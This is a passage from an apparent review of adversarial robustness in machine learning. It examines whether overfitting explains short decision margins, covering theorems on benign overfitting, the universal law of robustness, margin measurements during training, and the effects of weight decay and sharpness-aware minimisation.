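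As with a tilted boundary, you can't detect this weakness from test error, because natural inputs vary too little in the direction of the attack. Their standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, and the perturbation is ten times as long.

Changing λ shows how accuracy and robustness compete. The table keeps everything else the same and uses the same approximation.

| Variance λ of each further direction | Average signal weight | Added test error | Largest output change per unit of perturbation |
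|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.91 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻² | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.2 |

When λ is 10⁻², the tails are so long that the interpolator uses them to fit much of the signal as well as the noise, which halves the signal weight. Accurate prediction despite overfitting requires kλ to be much smaller than n. This also makes the noise-fitting weights long, because their squared length is n/(kλ).

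### When noise makes the weights explode

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this conflict is general. They define adversarial risk as the expected squared difference between the prediction for an attacked input and the true value for the original input. For a linear model with weights w and an ℓ2 budget ε, the squared difference at each input is

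(ordinary error + ε · ‖w‖₂)²

where the ordinary error is the size of the model's error before the attack. In the worked example, a budget of 0.1 raises the average from 0.02 to about 1.25.

Their first theorem uses Bartlett and colleagues' assumptions about the data. It also requires that the true weight vector has finite length and independent random signs, and that the noise doesn't fade too quickly as the sample grows. If overfitting is benign, the minimum-norm interpolator's ordinary risk tends to zero as n grows, while its adversarial risk tends to infinity at any fixed budget. The result depends on noise, because without it the interpolator is a projection of the true weight vector and can't be longer than that vector.

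Their second theorem covers ridge regression, which minimises the squared training errors plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. In the worked example, a penalty of 9 times the squared length reduces the largest output change per unit from 10 to about 1.4, and the added test error falls slightly, from 0.020 to 0.017. The resulting model no longer fits the training data exactly.

Hao and Zhang show that this remedy can fail if the signal is spread over many directions. They also assume that the noise is moderate and that the input variances and true weights decline slowly from one direction to the next. Under these conditions, no penalty can keep adversarial risk bounded while reducing ordinary error as fast as the interpolator does. The ordinary error may still tend to zero, but more slowly. This result doesn't apply to the worked example, because its signal lies in one direction.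 Hao and Zhang acknowledge that in such cases a model can be both accurate and robust if it uses only the leading directions, although in practice we may not know how many to keep.

Donhauser and colleagues (2021) found a milder effect in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They studied linear regression and classification in the limit of large samples, with Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction. The minimum-norm interpolator had a higher adversarial risk than regularised models, but Hao and Zhang point out that the interpolator was about as sensitive as the true function.

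Interpolation can hurt robustness even when the data has no noise. Suppose a linear model interpolates 50 noiseless examples in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each dimension and a true weight vector of length 1. The model recovers about half of the squared length of the true weights, so its ordinary risk is 0.50. At an attack budget of 0.5, its adversarial risk is about 1.02. Shrinking all its weights by 20% raises the ordinary risk only to 0.52 and lowers the adversarial risk to about 0.93, because an attack of a given size changes the output less when the weights are smaller.

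### Does a better interpolator avoid the problem?

Results about the minimum-norm interpolator don't show whether another interpolator would be more robust. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang derive limits for every interpolator, including nonlinear ones. They assume that the inputs are spread throughout the d-dimensional unit cube, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere. They also assume that the true function belongs to a class of smooth functions and that the noise has no heavy tails (for some results it must be Gaussian). They study how small the adversarial risk can be for the hardest function in that class.

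On ordinary data, interpolation need not slow down learning. A model can follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and jump to the noisy value in a tiny neighbourhood of each training example. But an attacker can move a new input to one of these points, as with mislabelled examples. Interpolation then increases the model's error under attack by the expected square of the largest random error among the training examples within the attacker's reach.

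Peng and Yang also consider models that fit each training value only to within some tolerance. The next table gives their results for a budget ε, with constant factors left out.

| Degree of interpolation | Tolerance | Consequence for adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At least √(log n) | The best possible rate is still achievable |
| Moderate | Between a constant and a power of log n below ½ | Once ε reaches n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n |
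| High, including exact fits | At most a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation | An extra cost of about n·εᵈ for small ε; no convergence to zero once ε reaches n^(−1/d) |

"Low interpolation" hardly requires a model to fit noise. The largest of 300 normally distributed errors is typically about three standard deviations, so a model allowed to miss every training value by that much can ignore the noise completely. The result therefore supports the overfitting account, since the damage comes from fitting individual errors closely.

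The number of dimensions affects how far this applies to images. With 300 examples in two dimensions, n^(−1/d) is about 0.06, or 6% of each variable's range. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, it is above 0.99, almost the full range of every pixel. Peng and Yang conclude that networks close to interpolation can't be optimally robust, but at the perturbation sizes ordinarily used for images, the minimum damage their theorem guarantees is close to zero. Images also don't fill the cube of possible pixel values, so a theorem for data near a lower-dimensional surface could give a different result.

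In one-dimensional simulations with a cubic curve and 80 training examples, an attack with a budget of 0.05 raised the median risk of a smooth local estimate from 0.072 to 0.158, and that of an interpolating version from 0.093 to 0.827. On another curve, with a budget of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples reduced the smooth estimate's adversarial risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating version's from 1.233 to 2.246.

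Peng and Yang also trained a network on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median ordinary error over 100 random splits of the data rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When each variable could be changed by up to a tenth of its range, the adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20 and ordinary error at epoch 30. When they used all the available variables, adversarial error rose less sharply, which agrees with the theory, but the extra variables also made the predictions more accurate. The results varied widely between splits, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of fitting noise from other effects of long training.

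### Can more parameters make an interpolator smoother?

A model that passes through every noisy value need not be steep if it has enough parameters to bend gently between them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove how many it needs. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions to well below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies, apart from constants and logarithms,

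L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit the data, but keeping L at a constant size takes about nd. The law assumes that the labels contain noise, the parameters aren't enormous, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or are a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means any smooth function of the inputs is close to its average almost everywhere. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

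The idea behind the proof is simplest for random labels of +1 and −1:

1. Choose a function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Isoperimetry makes it nearly constant over most inputs, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, leaving out logarithmic factors.
3. One of these functions is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law.

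For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, nd is about 154 million. A model with 1.5 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10.

Hao and Zhang's linear result doesn't contradict the law, although they present their theorems as disproving the conjecture that overparameterisation with benign overfitting helps robustness. A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so p = d and the bound is √n for any d. In the worked example, √n is 10, the same as the length of the weight vector, though the high-variance signal direction doesn't strictly satisfy the law's assumptions. That model has a hundred times as many parameters as training examples, but only a hundredth of the nd parameters that the law requires for a constant L.

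Hao and Zhang's theorem about two-layer networks is stronger evidence against the conjecture. It covers wide networks with many more than nd parameters, and shows that gradient descent gives them a small ordinary risk but an exploding adversarial risk. The theorem assumes that the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear function of them, which Bartlett and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic. Still, it shows that training may not produce a smooth fit even when the network has enough parameters for one.

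A smooth fit does not have to predict well. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit by placing a gentle bump of the right height at each training example. The resulting function fits every training value, but it returns zero for any input far from all the training examples. They describe the relationship between training error, worst-case smoothness and robustness on new data as an open problem.

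A model with too few parameters isn't necessarily fragile at most inputs either, because the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest place in input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolating function can have an exponentially small average squared gradient, so it may be steep only in regions that new inputs almost never reach. The law also doesn't apply to a small model if training stops when its error reaches the noise level.

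Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In earlier experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising until about 3 million. If digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed for robustness. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The experiments measured robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on test images, whereas the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

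The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker lower bound of √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any bounded data, which doesn't rule out a smooth fit with only about n parameters. It also proves that every interpolator, however large, needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d). For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, that bound is barely above 1, so it isn't an obstacle in practice.

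### From regression to classification margins

Later work brings the law closer to classification. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as one score per class. But these results still concern Lipschitz constants, and a large constant weakens the lower bound on the margin without implying that the margin is short.

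Any change in the output counts as an error in regression, but in classification a change matters only if it reverses the order of the scores, which depends on its size relative to the original score. Suppose we use the worked regression as a classifier that predicts one class for positive outputs and the other for negative ones. The true weight is 1, and the noise has added weights of length 10 at right angles to it. This tilts the boundary by 84° and shrinks margins to about 10% of their proper length.

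If the true weight is 10 instead, fitting the same noise adds the same weights, but the boundary tilts by only 45° and margins keep about 71% of their length. The attacker can still move the output by 10ε through the noise-fitting weights alone. Fitting the noise therefore adds as much unwanted sensitivity to the regression output as before, but shrinks the classifier's margins much less.

Fitting the data also means something different in classification. A regression model must match each noisy number, but a classifier only has to put each example on the side of the boundary that matches its label. Small errors in a score don't matter, although wrong labels still do. When wrong labels are rare, the outcome can be much better than in the regressions Hao and Zhang studied. They cite work by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which adversarially robust linear classifiers overfit benignly at low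 noise levels.

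## Do margins shrink because networks overfit?

Researchers can make a model fragile on purpose by adding label noise or spare dimensions. That doesn't tell us whether overfitting shortens the margins of ordinary image networks, whose training labels are mostly correct. To find out, researchers can measure margins directly. If overfitting is responsible, we would expect three things:

- Margins should fall when the network begins to overfit, which usually means when test error starts to rise.
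- Margins should be shorter at test images than at training images, because the network has fitted its boundary to the training images only.
- Margins should recover when correctly labelled training data are abundant, because accidental patterns average out in a large sample.

### Margins fall while test error is still falling

Mickisch and colleagues tested the first two predictions by training a convolutional network for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. After each epoch, they measured margins in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by running DeepFool on 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images.

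Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped after the first epoch, then fell quickly for several epochs and more slowly after that. Test error fell significantly during parts of this decline, and overall, accuracy tended to be higher when margins were smaller. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, test error was close to zero almost from the start, but the average margin still shrank slightly. Mickisch and colleagues mention the same trend on CIFAR-10 but leave those results for a later version of the paper.

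The second prediction failed too. Average margins at training and test images did not differ significantly at any stage.

Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the shrinking margins. Overfitting can bring a boundary unnecessarily close to the data, but it should also reduce test accuracy, which improved while the margins shrank. They also considered whether the networks were too small to be both accurate and robust, so they retrained the same architectures with half of the images in every batch replaced by adversarial examples made with PGD. Margins then stayed much larger, and on MNIST the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. The architectures therefore allowed larger margins than ordinary training produced.

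Part of the decline may come from how training corrects mistakes. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, probably because training pushes the boundary towards them until it passes them. An image has a very short margin just after the boundary passes it. Suppose nine correctly classified images have margins of 1, and training corrects a tenth, which ends up 0.1 from the boundary. The average margin of the correctly classified images falls to 0.91, although the margins of the original nine haven't changed. Mickisch and colleagues conclude from the full distributions that this explains only part of the decline.

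DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the margin, so its estimates could also fall because it finds shorter paths to the decision boundary in later epochs. Mickisch and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements with other attacks and with methods that give lower bounds.

### Overfitting that test error doesn't reveal

A defender of the overfitting account can reply that falling test error doesn't rule out overfitting. A network learns real patterns and fits accidents of the training data at the same time, and test error measures only the net effect. Suppose that between two epochs, the patterns a network learns remove 250 errors from a large test set and the accidents it fits add 50. The number of test errors falls by 200, but it would have fallen by 250 if the network hadn't fit the accidents.

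The accidents may add very few errors. In Tanay and Griffin's tilting example, the boundary moved much closer to the data but only 0.2% of predictions changed. That change could raise test error by at most 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to miss while the network was still improving by several points.

Equal margins at training and test images also don't rule out overfitting. If a network overfits by bending its boundary around individual training images, training margins should be larger than test margins. But if it overfits by tilting the whole boundary, the boundary ends up close to both sets of images. Equal margins are therefore evidence against local bending but not against tilting.

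Networks can bend their boundaries locally, so the equal margins are not simply due to an inability to do so. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) replaced 100 of a trained CIFAR-10 network's training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels. After a little more training, the boundary had moved much further away from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. It changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

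If fitting accidents of the training data doesn't raise error on new data, it isn't overfitting in the usual sense, and if it raises error too little to measure, test error can't confirm the overfitting account. A better test is to remove the accidents and see whether the margins widen again.

### Training on 66 million labelled images

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, came close to doing this with artificial images. Each image is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a single curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. They used a program to compute the correct label from the curve's coordinates, so they could generate as many accurately labelled images as they wanted.

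They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on about 66 million images from a variant called SineNet. The network saw each image only once, so it had little opportunity to fit quirks of individual images. It classified 98.75% of new images correctly. When trained the same way on about 33,000 images, each seen many times, it reached only 89.35%, and with about 2 million it reached 97.95%.

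The network was still easy to attack. PGD perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.15 reduced its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, a change of that size alters each pixel by 0.0025, less than one step on a 255-step scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to the data manifold. The attacker changed the numbers that generate the curve instead of the pixels, so every attacked image was still one the generator could produce. They recomputed the true label each time, in case the attack had made or removed a crossing. The most effective of nine attack sizes reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. The unrestricted attack had lowered accuracy by about 86 percentage points and this one lowered it by about 4, so the restriction shrank the drop by more than 90%. The comparison isn't exact, because the sizes of the two attacks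 are measured in different units. But making the restricted attack larger didn't help, because large changes often altered the true label or made the image easier to classify.

The restricted attack worked mostly on curves close to gaining or losing a crossing, which people also find difficult, while the pixel attack worked on almost any image, even those with obvious labels.

Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the pixels during training to fill in the space around the manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Noise is a form of regularisation, so this improvement alone doesn't show whether overfitting was the problem. But the network without noise had already trained on 66 million different images, so the noise more likely helped by adding inputs that the original data never included.

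Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels supports this explanation. Test accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best attack along the manifold reduced it only to 98.62%. Without noise training, however, the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The extra pixels made the task easier but gave the attacker many more directions that lead off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell saw a similar effect when they added empty dimensions to two circles.

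Abundant clean data did not produce long margins, so the third prediction fails in its strong form. Overfitting to a smaller sample might still shorten margins further, which one could measure by running the same attack on networks trained with 33,000, 2 million and 66 million images. Accuracy was also still improving with more data, so the network had more to learn even after training on 66 million images. Kindermans and Staats nevertheless expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would have adversarial examples.

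### Margins are short where the features are

If chance patterns in the training sample don't explain why the boundary is close to the data, patterns that really predict the class might. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by measuring margins in different directions.

They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the classes differed along one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A large network classified every test input correctly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction, but 102 within three random dimensions at right angles to it. The network's boundary therefore depended largely on the useful direction, although the network had far more parameters than it needed to fit the noise too.

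For real images, they used a transform that separates smooth patterns (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. When they trained new networks on images with the low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern of margins largely swapped too. This shows that the short margins depend on the information in the data and aren't fixed by the architecture.

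An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had short margins at all frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the training images, keeping a quarter of the frequency components, and trained a new network. Its margins at high frequencies were very long. Its accuracy on the original test images was about 90%, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. High-frequency detail therefore adds about three percentage points of accuracy on unseen images, so it can't consist only of chance patterns in the training images. At least some of the short margins at high frequencies come from features that generalise.

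This result seems to conflict with the theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, in which a network stays sensitive to directions that are absent from the training data. The filtered images had no high-frequency content, yet the network became insensitive to it. This may be because the theorem covers only a simple network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so learning from low frequencies can also change its response to high ones.

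In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on data with two features, each of which reliably separated the classes. The first needed only a straight boundary, but the classes were close together along it. The second needed a boundary that switched back and forth between the classes, but it allowed a margin of 5. When inputs were 0.2 or less from the middle along the first feature, the network relied on the second. At 0.5 it suddenly switched to the first, which left a margin of about 0.5 even though a margin of 5 was possible. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

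Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that overfitting can't be the cause, because test accuracy was perfect throughout. Tilted boundaries show that perfect test accuracy isn't enough to prove this. The design of the data is better evidence, since every label was correct and both features were reliable for new inputs. The network learned the boundary with the shorter margin because it was simpler. This apparently happened because training favours boundaries that keep each class in one connected region.

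### The boundary is close in many directions

Overfitting could also create narrow spikes in the boundary that reach towards an image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how wide the nearby stretches of boundary are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the prediction. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within each resulting subspace.

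The boundary was close throughout these subspaces, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. The table gives the share of the 100 images whose prediction changed when they moved the image a given ℓ2 distance along the first or the tenth direction. These shares come from dividing the reported accuracies by each network's accuracy on unchanged images.

| Distance moved | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
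|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the ordinary network, a change of 0.25 along the tenth direction was nearly as effective as one along the first. Paiton and colleagues say this contradicts both Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets of error and the idea that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them.

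A simple tilted boundary doesn't fit these measurements either. If the boundary between two classes were flat, only the first direction would lead to it, and every direction at right angles to that one would run parallel to it. With ten classes, each image has nine rival classes, so flat boundaries could supply at most nine such directions. The boundary is close in 50 directions, so it must curve. Tanay and Griffin did suggest that deep networks tilt in a non-linear way, which these results neither confirm nor rule out.

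Paiton and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The two ordinary networks had similar distances to the boundary. Adversarial training affected these distances far more than architecture or test accuracy did. The less accurate training method also gave the longer margins. In the networks used for the table, the adversarially trained one classified 90.83% of unchanged test images correctly and the ordinary one 95.25%. If overfitting were the main reason margins differ between networks, we would expect the more accurate network to have the longer margins.

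The comparison covers only four CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination, although repeated training runs on MNIST gave consistent results. The researchers list the link between boundary curvature and overfitting as a subject for future work.

### Robustness that appears late in training

Some networks become harder to attack when they keep training long after fitting their data, even though the extra training should give them more opportunity to overfit. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and repeatedly attacked it with PGD. Robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was almost as high as ordinary test accuracy by 200,000 steps.

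They call this delayed robustness. They also observed it in other convolutional networks and in a fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, where we might expect overfitting to be severe.

Their explanation concerns the points at which neurons switch on or off. Between these points, the kind of network they studied is exactly linear. They counted how many neurons switch within a tiny neighbourhood of each image. The count fell early in training, rose, and then fell again as the switching points moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary. Robustness appeared during this last phase. But a network that is linear around an image isn't necessarily robust there, because if its score changes steeply, a small change to the image can still cross the boundary.

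The attack was also fairly weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156 from where the attack started, which is less than the largest budget of 0.20. Long training can make gradients vanish, as Burfitt and colleagues observed, so some of the late robustness may be gradient masking.

A follow-up makes it less likely that this explains all of the late robustness. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) again found robustness emerging late, this time using AutoAttack. Their perturbation limit on MNIST was 0.03 (about 8/255), roughly an eighth of the limit Sanyal and colleagues used on their artificial digits. They connect the effect to a few intermediate values in the network that grow far larger than the rest and push inputs away from the switching points. When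 they set the four largest values to zero in a small image network, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 40% to 22%. Setting four random values to zero reduced it only to 39%. However, removing the largest values also cut ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, so it damaged more than the network's robustness.

Mickisch and colleagues, in contrast, found that margins kept shrinking when they trained for longer. The two groups used different networks and attacks, and nobody has shown which difference matters. Humayun and colleagues report that delayed robustness doesn't occur with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's intermediate values during training. Their result therefore doesn't apply to many standard image networks, but it shows that fitting the training data for longer doesn't always make a network easier to attack.

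Earlier experiments in which longer training increased vulnerability used noisy training data. When most labels are correct, a network has less noise to fit after it has learned the main patterns, which may be why longer training can instead reduce vulnerability.

### Do margins predict generalisation?

If overfitting both shortens margins and worsens test performance, networks with longer margins should generalise better. There is some evidence of this in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), which Mickisch and colleagues cite. Jiang and colleagues estimated the margins of training images with a single step of a simplified DeepFool, and found that a measure based on these estimates correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy.

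Larger margins can correlate with better generalisation even if overfitting explains little of the vulnerability to adversarial examples. Suppose one network has margins of around 0.5/255 and another, which generalises better, has margins of around 1/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 would still succeed on nearly every image in both.

Burfitt and colleagues measured how much decision boundary lies near the data, which they call boundary volume. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Convolutional networks with lower boundary volume were more accurate on new images, but for fully connected networks the relationship varied by dataset. A network with low boundary volume can still have a small margin, because even a small amount of boundary can run very close to an image.

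Other comparisons give the opposite result. Over later epochs, the Fashion-MNIST network became more accurate and its margins shrank. Higher resolution made the curve classifier more accurate but easier to attack, and adversarial training lengthened margins on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy. Whether longer margins go with better or worse generalisation therefore depends on what differs between the networks being compared.

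## Does regularisation increase the margin and lower attack success?

Comparing networks that happen to have different margins does not show what causes the difference, so researchers have also changed how networks are trained. If overfitting brings the boundary close to the data, a regulariser that reduces overfitting should lengthen margins and make attacks fail more often. Weight decay, dropout, early stopping and sharpness-aware minimisation are general regularisers. People use them to improve accuracy on new data, and none of them explicitly uses the distance between an input and the boundary. Other training methods lengthen margins directly. Researchers can use these to learn how long margins could be, but not why ordinary training leaves them short.

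### Why smaller weights need not mean longer margins

Weight decay is an ℓ2 penalty on a network's weights. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that shrinking the weights doesn't by itself change a network's predictions. They consider a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. The neurons have no biases (constants added to their inputs), so multiplying every weight by a positive number λ multiplies the first layer's output by λ, the second layer's by λ², and the logits of a network with l layers by λˡ.

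In a four-layer network, halving all the weights divides the logits by 16. An image with a logit gap of 16 then has a gap of 1, but every input keeps its highest-scoring class, so the boundary and the margins don't change.

Weight decay can still move the boundary by changing which training examples matter. Galloway and colleagues explain this for a linear classifier. Let d be an example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. The usual loss is then

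log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · d))

Each example's influence on the boundary is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(‖w‖₂ · d)), where d is its signed distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side. For instance, d is 2 for an example 2 units away on the correct side and −0.1 for one 0.1 units away on the wrong side.

| Length of the weight vector | Pull of the correct example | Pull of the misclassified example |
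|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Weight decay can undo boundary tilting by shortening the weights. When the weights are long, a few awkward examples determine where the boundary goes, as they did in Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin SVM. As the weights shorten, all the examples come to influence the boundary almost equally, and it turns towards that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

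### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues had used to demonstrate adversarial examples. The original classifier got 1.6% of test images wrong, and 99% wrong after a fast gradient sign attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. This is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, so no stronger ℓ∞ attack of the same size could overturn these results.

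A strong ℓ2 penalty on the weights reduced the error under attack to 64%, and an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, reduced it to 43%. Attack success among correctly classified images fell from 99% to about 62% and 41% respectively, so many margins had risen above the attack budget. The ℓ1 penalty helps more against this attack because a linear classifier's ℓ∞ margin is its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. But a strong ℓ1 penalty also concentrates the weight on a few pixels, which an attacker can exploit if allowed to change a small number of pixels by any amount.

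Both penalties raised the error on unattacked images to about 4%. A regulariser that only removed overfitting would have lowered this error. Some of the gain may still come from less overfitting, but these classifiers were regularised beyond the point of best accuracy and were underfitting.

Galloway and colleagues still argue that most adversarial examples seen in practice result from overfitting, and that researchers dismissed weight decay too early. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a small ℓ1 penalty on the first layer of one network, and the only figure they reported for it was a training error of 5%.

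The effect was smaller for colour images. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer CIFAR-10 network without biases, once with weight decay and once without. For ℓ∞ budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by 6.8 at most. Beyond 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, though its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. The two accuracy curves were offset but had similar slopes, so part of the difference may reflect better accuracy on unattacked images. Masked gradients probably don't explain the gain, because weight decay keeps logits small, which leaves the attacker usable gradients.

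*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that ordinary networks trained with different amounts of weight decay had similar accuracy on unattacked images but differed in robustness. The same happened in adversarially trained networks, even when the experimenters lowered the learning rate just before the networks with less weight decay began to overfit. Stronger weight decay still gave better robustness, so it did more than delay overfitting.

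The evidence on dropout is more limited. Goodfellow and colleagues found no significant benefit, and Burfitt and colleagues' dropout experiments measured boundary volume instead of margins.

Early stopping of ordinary training helps in some settings but not in others. It limited the damage from wrong labels in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments. In Mickisch and colleagues' networks, it would have kept margins larger but reduced accuracy. In the networks that became robust late in training, it would have prevented that improvement.

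### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most steeply.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

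SAM usually improves accuracy on new data and doesn't train the network on adversarial examples, so it is a useful test of whether a method designed to improve generalisation also improves robustness.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers attack success, at least against PGD with very small budgets. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125). The last column is calculated from the other two. SGD and Adam are the two standard training algorithms.

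| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 85% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 66% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 54% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5% | 48.1% | 50% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 45% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2, 128/255) | 89.2% | 84.8% | 5% |

With ρ = 0.4, SAM raised robust accuracy by 17 points under PGD and by 20 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the improvement was not specific to PGD. Attack success also gives an upper bound on the margin. At ρ = 0.2, the attack succeeded on half of the correctly classified images, so their median margin was at most about 0.125. The median margin was smaller after training with SGD.

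These margins are still tiny. An ℓ2 change of 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about half a step on the 255-step scale. When Wei and colleagues let PGD change every value by up to 2/255, it succeeded on 84% of the correctly classified images even after SAM training with ρ = 0.4, compared with 91% after standard training. At the usual budget of 8/255, SAM would probably make almost no difference.

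Better generalisation doesn't explain the pattern in the table. Clean accuracy peaked at ρ = 0.2 and then fell almost to the level of SGD, while robustness kept improving. Of the two standard algorithms, SGD was only 0.6 points more accurate than Adam on unattacked images, but its robust accuracy was more than twice as high. If overfitting determined both clean accuracy and robustness, a change that more than doubled robust accuracy should have had a clearer effect on clean accuracy.

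Results varied in other experiments. On CIFAR-100, SAM improved clean accuracy from 76.5% to 78.7% and robust accuracy from 11.4% to 25.4%. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried SAM on a small language model that classifies film reviews. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the success rate of one word-substitution attack fell from 22.7% to 17.1%, and another's fell from 84.1% to 74.5%.

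Very mild adversarial training protected against attacks better than SAM at almost the same clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained a network on images attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.6% after standard training, and it classified 84.5% of images correctly under PGD at 32/255. The best SAM network classified 64.4% correctly under the same attack. Most of the avoidable vulnerability at 32/255 therefore remained after SAM, though the comparison used only PGD.

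### A loss based on the linearised margin

Instead of hoping that a general regulariser lengthens margins, a training method can estimate each margin and penalise short ones. Elsayed and colleagues use the same linear estimate as DeepFool's first step. If g(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, the linearised margin is

r = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖ (in the dual norm)

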